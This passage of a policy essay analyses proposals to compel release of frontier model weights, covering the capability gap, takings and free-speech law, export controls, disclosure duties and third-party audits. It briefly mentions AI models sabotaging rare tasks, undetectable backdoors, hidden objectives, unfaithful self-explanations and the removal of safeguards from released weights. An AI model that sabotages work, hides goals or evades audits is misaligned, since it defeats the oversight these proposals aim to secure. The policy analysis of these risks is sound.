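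The choice of tests can distort the measured gap between open and closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set is a poor way to compare models from several years. On an old test where every model scores 95%, the gap seems to vanish. Luck can also make the gap look too long. *How far behind are open models?*, a post about such measurements, observes that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. If testers try more closed models than open ones, that lucky model is more likely to be closed.

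The estimates in the table all start from an open model's score and look back to when a closed model first reached it. Defenders would rather know how long it will be until the best closed model's abilities become public, which could be longer or shorter than these estimates. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. As it turned out, GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months after Mythos Preview. AISI has since found, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Moonshot's latest model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. It says the gap has broadly held.

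Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months also leaves out differences in price. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about \$85 with the closed models, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model, and so may not need the best model.

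### What a mandate would change

Gold's mandate would remove two protections. Under voluntary release, defenders get some months with the best closed models before everyone has something similar, and a developer can keep a model's weights private if it thinks the model is too dangerous.

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Baptista and Chen, Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. If a law required Anthropic to publish Fable 5's weights, anyone could remove the safeguards and have something close to Mythos 5.

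Supporters of a mandate can reply that the delay is only a few months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restricting the best closed models makes little difference when freely available ones have nearly caught up. If everyone will have an ability by spring anyway, releasing it the autumn before may seem to add little risk in exchange for better oversight.

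How small depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that the harm from a newly public hacking ability starts at some monthly rate and halves every $T$ months as people repair their software. Suppose also that they work at the same speed whether or not attackers have the model yet. A delay of $g$ months then prevents this share of the total harm:

$$1 - 2^{-g/T}$$

A five-month delay prevents 69% of the harm if the harm halves every three months, but only 13% if it halves every two years. (These rates are invented for illustration.) So a delay of a few months can prevent most of the harm where repairs are quick, as with browsers and cloud services. Glasswing's members found 10,000 flaws, which suggests that defenders can get a lot done in that time. Each new closed model also gives defenders another head start, which a mandate for open release would eliminate.

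The calculation favours delay in one respect, because it assumes that defenders can use the closed model while they wait. Defenders the developer has not given access gain much less from the delay. A mandate would give every hospital and small software project the best tools at once, which is a real benefit, but they would have to start fixing their systems on the same day that attackers could start using those tools.

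Uren's argument is stronger against the option to withhold. A company that keeps a model private because it could help someone make a biological weapon delays that misuse by only a few months if a competitor then publishes an equally capable model. Where defences take years to build, as they may against a new disease, such a short delay prevents little of the harm. Withholding protects people for longer only if every developer near the frontier does it, or if those that publish keep the dangerous knowledge out of their models.

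Competitors' lag behind the leading developers depends partly on the leaders withholding their weights. Competitors who could build on Fable and Astra would probably reach the next dangerous ability sooner, so the present gap of a few months is a poor measure of the harm a mandate would do. Legislators could let developers withhold models that fail a safety test, but outsiders would then lack the weights of the models they have most reason to inspect.

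## Whether the law could compel release

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a company to publish a model's weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes American open releases as voluntary and irregular. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish only a summary of their data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that companies can keep their weights and source code private.

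### Laws that reward openness

The EU's AI Act favours open models by reducing their developers' paperwork. Since August 2025, anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties, but not the others, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information about its use.

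Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to reach a separate agreement, so Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably does not qualify. The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations has it. A rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight per token. By that estimate, training the larger Olmo 3 on its six trillion tokens took about a ninth of the threshold, while a model that uses 104 billion weights at a time, as K3.1 Pro does, would exceed it after about 16 trillion tokens.

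The exemption therefore helps developers of less capable models but gives a company near the frontier almost no reason to release its model openly. Even a company that qualified would avoid only some documentation, and avoiding that work is worth far less than exclusive control of a good model.

Two other laws make allowances for what open-source developers can do, but neither requires anyone to release anything openly. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a California law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux often have no user accounts for collecting this information, and legislators revised the law to exempt systems that anyone may copy, redistribute and modify. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity.

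The Manhattan Institute proposes antitrust protection as a larger reward. AI companies have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. A company that accepted the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A company could also decline the protection and keep its models closed. That choice would make the proposal easier to defend in court than a mandate.

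### Weights as property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property only for public use and only if it pays fair compensation. The leading case on how this rule applies to trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto could not sell a pesticide without registering it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and it had spent more than \$23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted for registration. Congress then allowed the EPA to disclose much of the data and to use it when judging competitors' applications.

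The Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's secrets depended on the company's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what it could fairly have counted on when it spent the money and handed over the data. The answer therefore depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
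|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about keeping safety data secret | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would protect whatever the company marked as a trade secret | Possibly, if the company did not receive enough compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could disclose safety data | No |

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She thought publishing it would be a taking, but that the court needed more evidence to decide whether the EPA's internal use of it was one too. On that reasoning, a law that gave regulators access to a model would be less open to a takings challenge than one that made the weights public.

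Weights would probably count as trade secrets, because they are valuable and companies guard them closely. The result would then depend heavily on whether the developer trained the model before or after the mandate became law. A company that trains a model afterward knows the terms in advance, as Monsanto did after 1978. A company with an existing model can argue that it invested under laws that protected its secrets. Its position would be better than Monsanto's before 1972, because Monsanto had given its data to the government without a promise of secrecy. A mandate like Gold's, which names models already on sale, would be easier to defend if it covered only future ones.

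Even then, *Monsanto* might not be enough to uphold a mandate. The Court treated disclosure after 1978 as a condition of receiving a government benefit, the registration. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned growers required to hand over part of their raisin crop, the Court refused to treat permission to sell ordinary produce as a benefit of that kind. It distinguished raisins from pesticides, which are dangerous. Supporters of a mandate would therefore want to persuade a court that frontier models are dangerous too, but that danger is also the main argument against publishing them.

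The pesticide law also required less disclosure than a release mandate would. It generally kept manufacturing processes secret, and it barred the EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Releasing a model's weights would give rivals the product itself, whereas Monsanto's rivals still had to make the chemical after reading its toxicity studies. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) may be a closer comparison. In that case, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish.

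If a court found a taking, Congress could still require release, but it would have to pay. The Supreme Court told Monsanto to seek compensation instead of an order stopping the EPA, and accepted that a taking can serve the public even when competitors gain the most from it. Compensation for a leading model could be enormous. Paying it would also defeat one purpose of Gold's law, because a developer that got back the value of its lost monopoly would have as much reason to race as before.

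The Manhattan Institute's exchange fits *Monsanto* better because antitrust protection is a benefit that only the government can give, and a company can decline it.

A case now before the Supreme Court could change the test. An Oregon law makes drug companies explain some of their price increases to the state, which publishes the explanations and can include trade secrets if it finds that disclosing them is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026), the drug companies complain that the judges denied them any expectation of secrecy because they had chosen to work in a highly regulated industry. If that reasoning stands, AI developers' property claims will weaken as governments regulate the developers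 more.

xAI, the maker of Grok, filed a brief in the case in March 2026. In June the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the appeal. The Court goes on to hear roughly 70 to 75% of the cases in which it asks, according to a figure that Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, quotes. (Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, opposes Oregon's law.)

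### Weights as speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts review a disclosure law under one of three standards, and the choice of standard often determines whether the law is upheld.

| Standard | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a private speaker says | A compelling interest, and a rule fitted narrowly to it |
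| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |

Whether a disclosure law survives a court challenge can depend on what it makes a company say, as two decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Oregon, show. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court sided with X because the law made the company take positions on controversial subjects. An Oregon law survived because it required drug companies to report on their own products and prices.

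The level of scrutiny also depends on who receives the information. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* explains that in the Ninth Circuit, a duty to report to the government faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement. A duty to tell the public directly generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Here too, a law that gave inspectors the weights would be easier to defend than one that required publication.

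A file of model weights may not count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody writes or reads weights for that purpose, so a court could decide that publishing them is more like handing over a machine than making a statement. The developer's speech claim would then fail, and it would have to rely on its property claim.

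If a court treated weights as speech, the mandate would be hard to defend as a way to inform consumers, because seeing the weights would not help a customer choose a chatbot. Under *Central Hudson*, the government would also have to explain why a less burdensome rule could not achieve its aim. If that aim were to find hidden faults, the developer would reply that inspectors could examine the model privately. The mandate might stand a better chance if it were meant to prevent one company from controlling the technology, since private inspection would not achieve that.

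Some people who favour open models say that the First Amendment protects a developer's freedom to publish weights. If it does, it probably also protects what the Supreme Court has called "the right to refrain from speaking at all", which a developer could cite against a law requiring release.

### xAI against California

xAI's lawsuit against California's AB 2013 is the most advanced test of these questions for AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets covering twelve topics, including the data's sources or owners, its size, when the developer collected it, whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information, how the developer cleaned it, and whether any of it is synthetic. The developer must also post a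 summary after a substantial update, such as one made by fine-tuning. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no general exemption for open-weight models, so publishing the weights does not excuse a developer from describing the data.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. The next day it posted a summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks that if California accepts such general summaries, it will be much harder for xAI to show that the law destroys anything valuable. Sokhansanj sees more force in the complaint that the law reaches back to models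 released before legislators passed it.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found xAI's property claims too abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI admitted many developers use overlapping datasets, but did not say that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. A developer defending its weights could point to a particular file that no competitor has, so the ruling is little help to supporters of a release mandate.

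Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied the *Central Hudson* test. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found it implausible that no consumer could use the information. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether it was trained on medical data. But he left open whether the law demands more than it needs to, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

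xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The company wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial list of its sources would show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks for factual product information in general terms. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyers where their power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not ruled, and the duty to publish remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions could stay open for years.

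A broad win for xAI could endanger much milder laws than a release mandate. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear it could threaten nearly all compulsory disclosure about AI, though opponents of the suit quoted in the article think xAI will probably lose. A win for California would do little to support a release mandate, because the state defends AB 2013 by stressing how little detail it requires. California could not make that argument for a law that required developers to release the entire model.

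### European trade-secret law

In the EU, a law requiring developers to publish their models would not conflict with the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016. The directive protects companies against people who obtain or reveal their secrets unlawfully, but it leaves in place laws that require disclosure, for reasons of public interest, to the public or to authorities.

Developers could still turn to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. Courts would ask whether publication was a proportionate way to reach the law's goal. As in the United States, the developer's best argument would probably be that regulators could inspect the model without everyone else receiving a copy. But European courts would weigh the benefit to the public directly against the company's loss, whereas American law starts from what the company could expect and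 what the government owes it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

A court might also compel openness if a company had promised it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its certificate of incorporation said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given it \$38 million, sued in a California state court in 2024, asking for an order that OpenAI make its research and technology available to the public. He withdrew that suit and began another in federal court a few months later.

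By the trial in spring 2026, openness had become a smaller part of the case. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer accused OpenAI's leaders of failing to open-source their technology as the company's founding charter required. But the main charge was that they had turned a charity into a business for their own profit. Musk asked for up to \$134 billion for OpenAI's non-profit arm, the removal of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts, and the reversal of the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. He did not ask for the models to be published. OpenAI's lawyer answered that no evidence showed that Musk had attached conditions to his donations.

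On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court did not decide whether the donations had created a charitable trust, whether such a trust would include a duty to share technology, or whether a judge could enforce that duty by ordering a company to publish its models.

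Even if Musk had won on all these points, the ruling would have applied only to a company that had made such a promise. The wording of OpenAI's certificate is also weak, because "seek to" and "when applicable" leave the company considerable room to keep a particular model closed. A developer that wanted to bind itself would have to specify which components it will publish and when.

### Powers to stop a release

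Recent American policy has moved toward controlling releases rather than requiring them. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which led to a federal framework for reviewing advanced models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

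The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls against two models already in use. It told Anthropic on 12 June that the company needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. (Fable 5 has since returned to public sale.)

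American export rules generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can freely obtain. A release mandate could therefore take a model out of the export system once its developer published it. If the government required an export licence before publication, the developer could not obey both laws.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill for the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators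 had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

A duty to publish like the one Gold proposes applies only to models on public sale, so it does not conflict with a government order that bars a company from offering a model at all. A power to block release can conflict with that duty when a model is safe enough to offer through a monitored service but not to give away. Suppose reviewers approve a chatbot because its filters stop people from using it to attack computer systems. The duty would require the company to publish weights that work without those filters. If the reviewers forbade publication, the company could not lawfully sell the chatbot either.

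Reviewers would then have to judge every model as if it had no filters, bans or monitoring. They would probably approve fewer models, and companies would keep more models for internal use. Approval would also be final in practice, because an agency could not suspend a published model the way the Commerce Department in effect suspended Anthropic's in June.

Congress could avoid the contradiction by requiring publication only after a model had passed a test designed for open release. The Manhattan Institute's exchange includes such a condition. A state would have less freedom, because federal law prevails when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, and the Senate bill might override the state's mandate anyway.

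### The letter for open weights

Nvidia organised the July open letter in response to possible restrictions. Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed it, according to Slater. The signatories argue that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security, and they ask governments to address real risks through targeted measures instead of sweeping limits. They want to keep the choice to publish but do not ask for a law compelling release, and some of them sell closed models.

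Anthropic did not sign the letter. The letter's approach has a weakness: developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam points out, so the publisher of an open-weight model could not comply with a targeted measure such as a duty to ban abusive users.

Slater favours openness but does not think open developers should be exempt from regulation. He argues that legal duties should match what a developer knows and controls. It would make little sense, for example, to hold a university responsible for monitoring everyone who downloads its model. The same principle allows the law to require testing before publication, when the developer still controls the only copy.

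A release mandate fits this principle badly. The developer would no longer decide whether to publish, yet under the Senate bill it would still have a duty to prevent catastrophic risks. If someone used the published weights in an attack, the developer could argue the law had forced it to give up safeguards that might have prevented the harm. Legislators would have to decide in advance whether to excuse the developer, which would leave victims without a claim against it, or to hold it liable for a release it could not refuse.

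## Disclosure and access requirements short of open release

A release mandate would give everyone the same model weights. But an applicant rejected by a bank, a newspaper checking whether a training set includes its articles, and an engineer looking for a backdoor need different information, and only the engineer could do much with the weights.

| Aim | Information needed | Who needs it | Does the developer have it? | Possible without publishing the weights? |
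|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden faults | Weights, training data, internal test results and logs | Skilled testers who don't answer to the company | Yes, though it may not know what the faults are | Mostly |
| Explaining a decision to the person affected | Which facts about the person mattered, and what would have changed the result | That person, and a regulator or court that can check the answer | Partly: it can rerun the model with different facts but can't describe the learned procedure | Yes |
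| Checking the data | Sources, filters and a way to search the data | Copyright holders, researchers and regulators | Mostly, apart from what its suppliers keep to themselves | Yes |
| Limiting company power | A working copy of the model and permission to use it | Competitors, customers and governments | Yes | Only in part |

Of the four aims, only limiting company power requires that people outside the company have copies of the model. Antitrust law, or a duty to sell access to everyone on equal terms, could partly limit that power, but customers would still lose the model if its maker withdrew it. For the other three aims, legislators can choose what a company must disclose and to whom.

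### Error rates as a trigger

Cofone and Strandburg propose "differentiated disclosure", in which different audiences get different information at different stages. They treat a bank or agency that makes decisions with an algorithm as an agent of the public, in the economist's sense of someone who acts for others and knows more than they do. Such an agent may skimp on accuracy and then resist disclosure because it would reveal this, so they oppose letting the decision maker choose what stays secret.

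At the first stage, the company discloses very little. It publishes how its decisions are distributed across social groups, along with what Cofone and Strandburg call an error profile, which shows how often the decisions are wrong, in which direction and for whom. They call a mistake in a person's favour a false positive and a mistake that harms the person a false negative.

Suppose a lender's model decides on 1,000 applications from two groups, with these (invented) results.

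| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 150 |
| Would repay, but the model refuses them (false negatives) | 20 (3.3%) | 18 (12%) |
| Would not repay | 200 | 50 |
| Would not repay, but the model approves them (false positives) | 60 (30%) | 2 (4%) |
| All errors | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) |

The lender could truthfully advertise that its model is right 90% of the time for both groups. But a creditworthy applicant in group B is 3.6 times as likely to be refused as one in group A. Three quarters of each group would repay, so different repayment rates don't explain the gap. COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, showed a similar pattern. Its overall error rates for black and white defendants were close, but its mistakes more often harmed black defendants and helped white ones.

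An average error rate can also hide a difference in total errors between groups. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system with a 10% overall error rate that is right 97% of the time for one group and 65% of the time for another. Those figures are consistent if the second group makes up about 22% of the people.

Figures like these would shift the burden of proof to the lender, though they would not prove discrimination. If the lender couldn't justify the pattern, it would have to disclose more, such as where its training data came from, how well the data represented each group and what outcome the model had learned to predict. An auditor might then examine the code or the model itself.

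A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot directly count how many it refused wrongly. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the errors by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or by using test data, and publishing the method with the figures. They would hold it against a company if it could produce no figures, and they think regulators might ban the company's system.

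### Gaming and secrecy

Companies often say that disclosure would let people game a system. Cofone and Strandburg answer that serious gaming requires four things:

- The system measures what it cares about only loosely.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- Changing it costs them little.
- The change improves their result without making them any more deserving.

Gaming is a serious objection to disclosure mainly for systems of middling quality. An accurate system is usually hard to game. For example, a charity may want to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for ten hours of volunteering, applicants who learn this can easily fake devotion. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, they would have to volunteer for 2,600 hours, and hardly anyone would do that just to get the job. When a system is very inaccurate, an applicant who adapts to its criteria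 may well be correcting a mistake. Even for systems of middling quality, the risk of gaming doesn't justify hiding the error rates or the sources of the data, which applicants can't change.

Cofone and Strandburg are similarly sceptical about trade secrets. Secrecy is supposed to let a company recover what it spent on an invention, but a bad system probably cost little and contains little worth copying. When a government commissions a system, the contract already pays for development. Even for a good commercial system, naming the data sources doesn't give a competitor the model.

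By the same reasoning, frontier companies have a strong case for keeping their weights secret, because weights cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy, but they have little justification for hiding how often their models fail.

The scheme fits loans, job applications and bail better than it fits a general chatbot. Cofone and Strandburg say generative systems need equivalent measures, such as a consistent bias in one direction, but to calculate an error rate, someone has to judge which answers were right. The scheme is also poorly suited to finding rare and dangerous behaviour. A model that sabotages one task in a million would have an excellent error profile, so a regulator would need other triggers for a closer look, such as an incident like the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests.

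### The right to an explanation

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. It claimed trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

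In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that a woman scored by a credit agency had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the agency to disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check her score. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

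The judges also held that a company can't avoid explaining a decision because the calculation is complicated. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the judges held that EU law doesn't allow this blanket rule.

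Publishing the weights of a large model would therefore not satisfy this duty. A company that uses a neural network must explain the procedure "actually applied", but nobody knows what that procedure is.

A company can follow the judges' suggestion without understanding how its model works, because it can test how the model responds to different facts. Suppose a lender uses a language model whose answers vary from run to run, and the model refuses an application in 92 of 100 runs. When the lender changes only the applicant's time at her current address, from six months to two years, the model refuses in 15 of 100 runs. The lender can then truthfully tell her that her short time at the address probably made the difference.

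A disclosure requirement should not rely on asking the model for its reasons, because the answer could be as fluent and as wrong as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds.

Changing the facts one at a time has weaknesses too. Several changes might each have reversed the decision, and a lender could report a harmless one while omitting that a different nationality would also have reversed it. A regulator should therefore be able to choose some of the tests. Courts also have not settled whether such tests are an acceptable explanation for a large language model's decision. The judges said only that the Austrian court "could" find them sufficient for credit scoring of this kind. If courts demand more, companies may have to stop leaving these decisions to large neural networks.

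*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should focus more on whether a decision is justifiable. A lender might then only need to show that the applicant's finances warranted a refusal, whatever happened inside the model. When nobody understands the model, this is easier than explaining its decision. But a lender could give a lawful reason for a refusal that had an unlawful cause, so somebody would still have to compare the model's error rates for different groups.

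The right also covers only decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice narrowed this gap by treating a credit score itself as a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

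The United States has no general right to an explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Lenders, however, must give specific reasons for refusing credit. The federal consumer-finance regulator had said that lenders could not avoid this duty by claiming their model was too complex to explain. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. Colorado will require explanations for a wider range of important decisions starting in January 2027.

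### What companies must tell the public

The EU requires developers to summarize their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the size of the data in broad bands, the names of the large public datasets used, whether the developer used licensed data or data from its own users, and the most heavily scraped websites (for larger companies, the top 10% of domains by volume). This is more specific than what companies have posted under California's AB 2013. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped its website, but not which articles the developer took.

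Neither summary lets anyone check the data for abuse images or leaked test questions. That requires searching the data, but the searcher doesn't need a copy. A developer could let a regulator or an approved researcher run searches on the developer's servers, which would avoid most of the copyright and privacy problems of publishing a dataset. In the experiment in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, an ordinary search tool could have found the documents that revealed it.

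In March, US representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, would write the detailed rules. According to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases, companies would have to disclose their training data sources, how they trained the model and whether they collect data from users. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) adds safety-test results and known risks, and says the bill applies to models with more than 10 million monthly users.

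Beyer does not want open release. "We don't want them giving away their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math," he told Bloomberg Government for *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a critic quoted in the article, thinks the bill would do more to create lawsuits than transparency. Companies already face suits over copyrighted training data, so a list of sources would help people sue. Whether that counts against the bill depends on whether the suits have merit.

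A more serious flaw is that the bill, according to Bill Sponsor's summary (2026), exempts open-source models. If the exemption covered any model with downloadable weights, a developer could qualify by publishing the weights without disclosing anything about its data or safety tests. The exemption should therefore depend on what the developer has disclosed.

In September, Semafor reported on a second bill, from two Democratic and two Republican senators, that would also have the FTC enforce disclosure duties (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Neither bill is law. An October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would cover some internal activity that a mandate limited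 to products on sale would miss.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI already requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and transparency reports that describe a model's intended uses and any outside evaluations, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

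Companies disclose unevenly when they have a choice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Newly added indicators and companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

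Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below average in 2025, although all three had published the weights of leading models. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose much more and stay in business, though IBM depends less than OpenAI or Anthropic on having the best model.

The index counts what companies disclose but doesn't check whether the disclosures are true, which would require access to the systems. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, disclosed a score that contradicted the one used to deny a customer her contract.

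### Access for chosen outsiders

Structured access can range from a few extra permissions to nearly the access an employee has. A developer might let researchers fine-tune a model on its servers, send them the activations for prompts they choose, or let them examine the weights on a computer in its offices under a confidentiality agreement. Testers learn more at each step, but the developer keeps the only copy of the model and can see what they do with it, which makes it harder to run tests the company doesn't expect.

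*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders audit the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. They would also cover models used only inside the company. Because a model or its software can change within days, each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they changed. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

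| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
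| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-4 is a very demanding standard. If developers can plant undetectable backdoors in language models, like those Goldwasser and colleagues described, auditors could reach AAL-4 only by also supervising training.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. But several of the paper's recommendations, such as having a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, would constrain auditors too.

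Two companies have since given evaluators much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. These terms are better than those of METR's October review of the company's risk report, which Anthropic could have stopped. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

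OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

A company's right to redact a report matters more if it covers the reviewers' conclusions as well as details. METR's reviewers could say that unpublished examples had made them think worse of Anthropic's monitoring. If a company could also remove that sentence, readers would think better of the monitoring than the reviewers did. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

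### Whether chosen auditors can be independent

Supporters of open release object that a company picks its own evaluators and can decline to renew their access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, as does any member of its staff who hopes to work for the company. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away.

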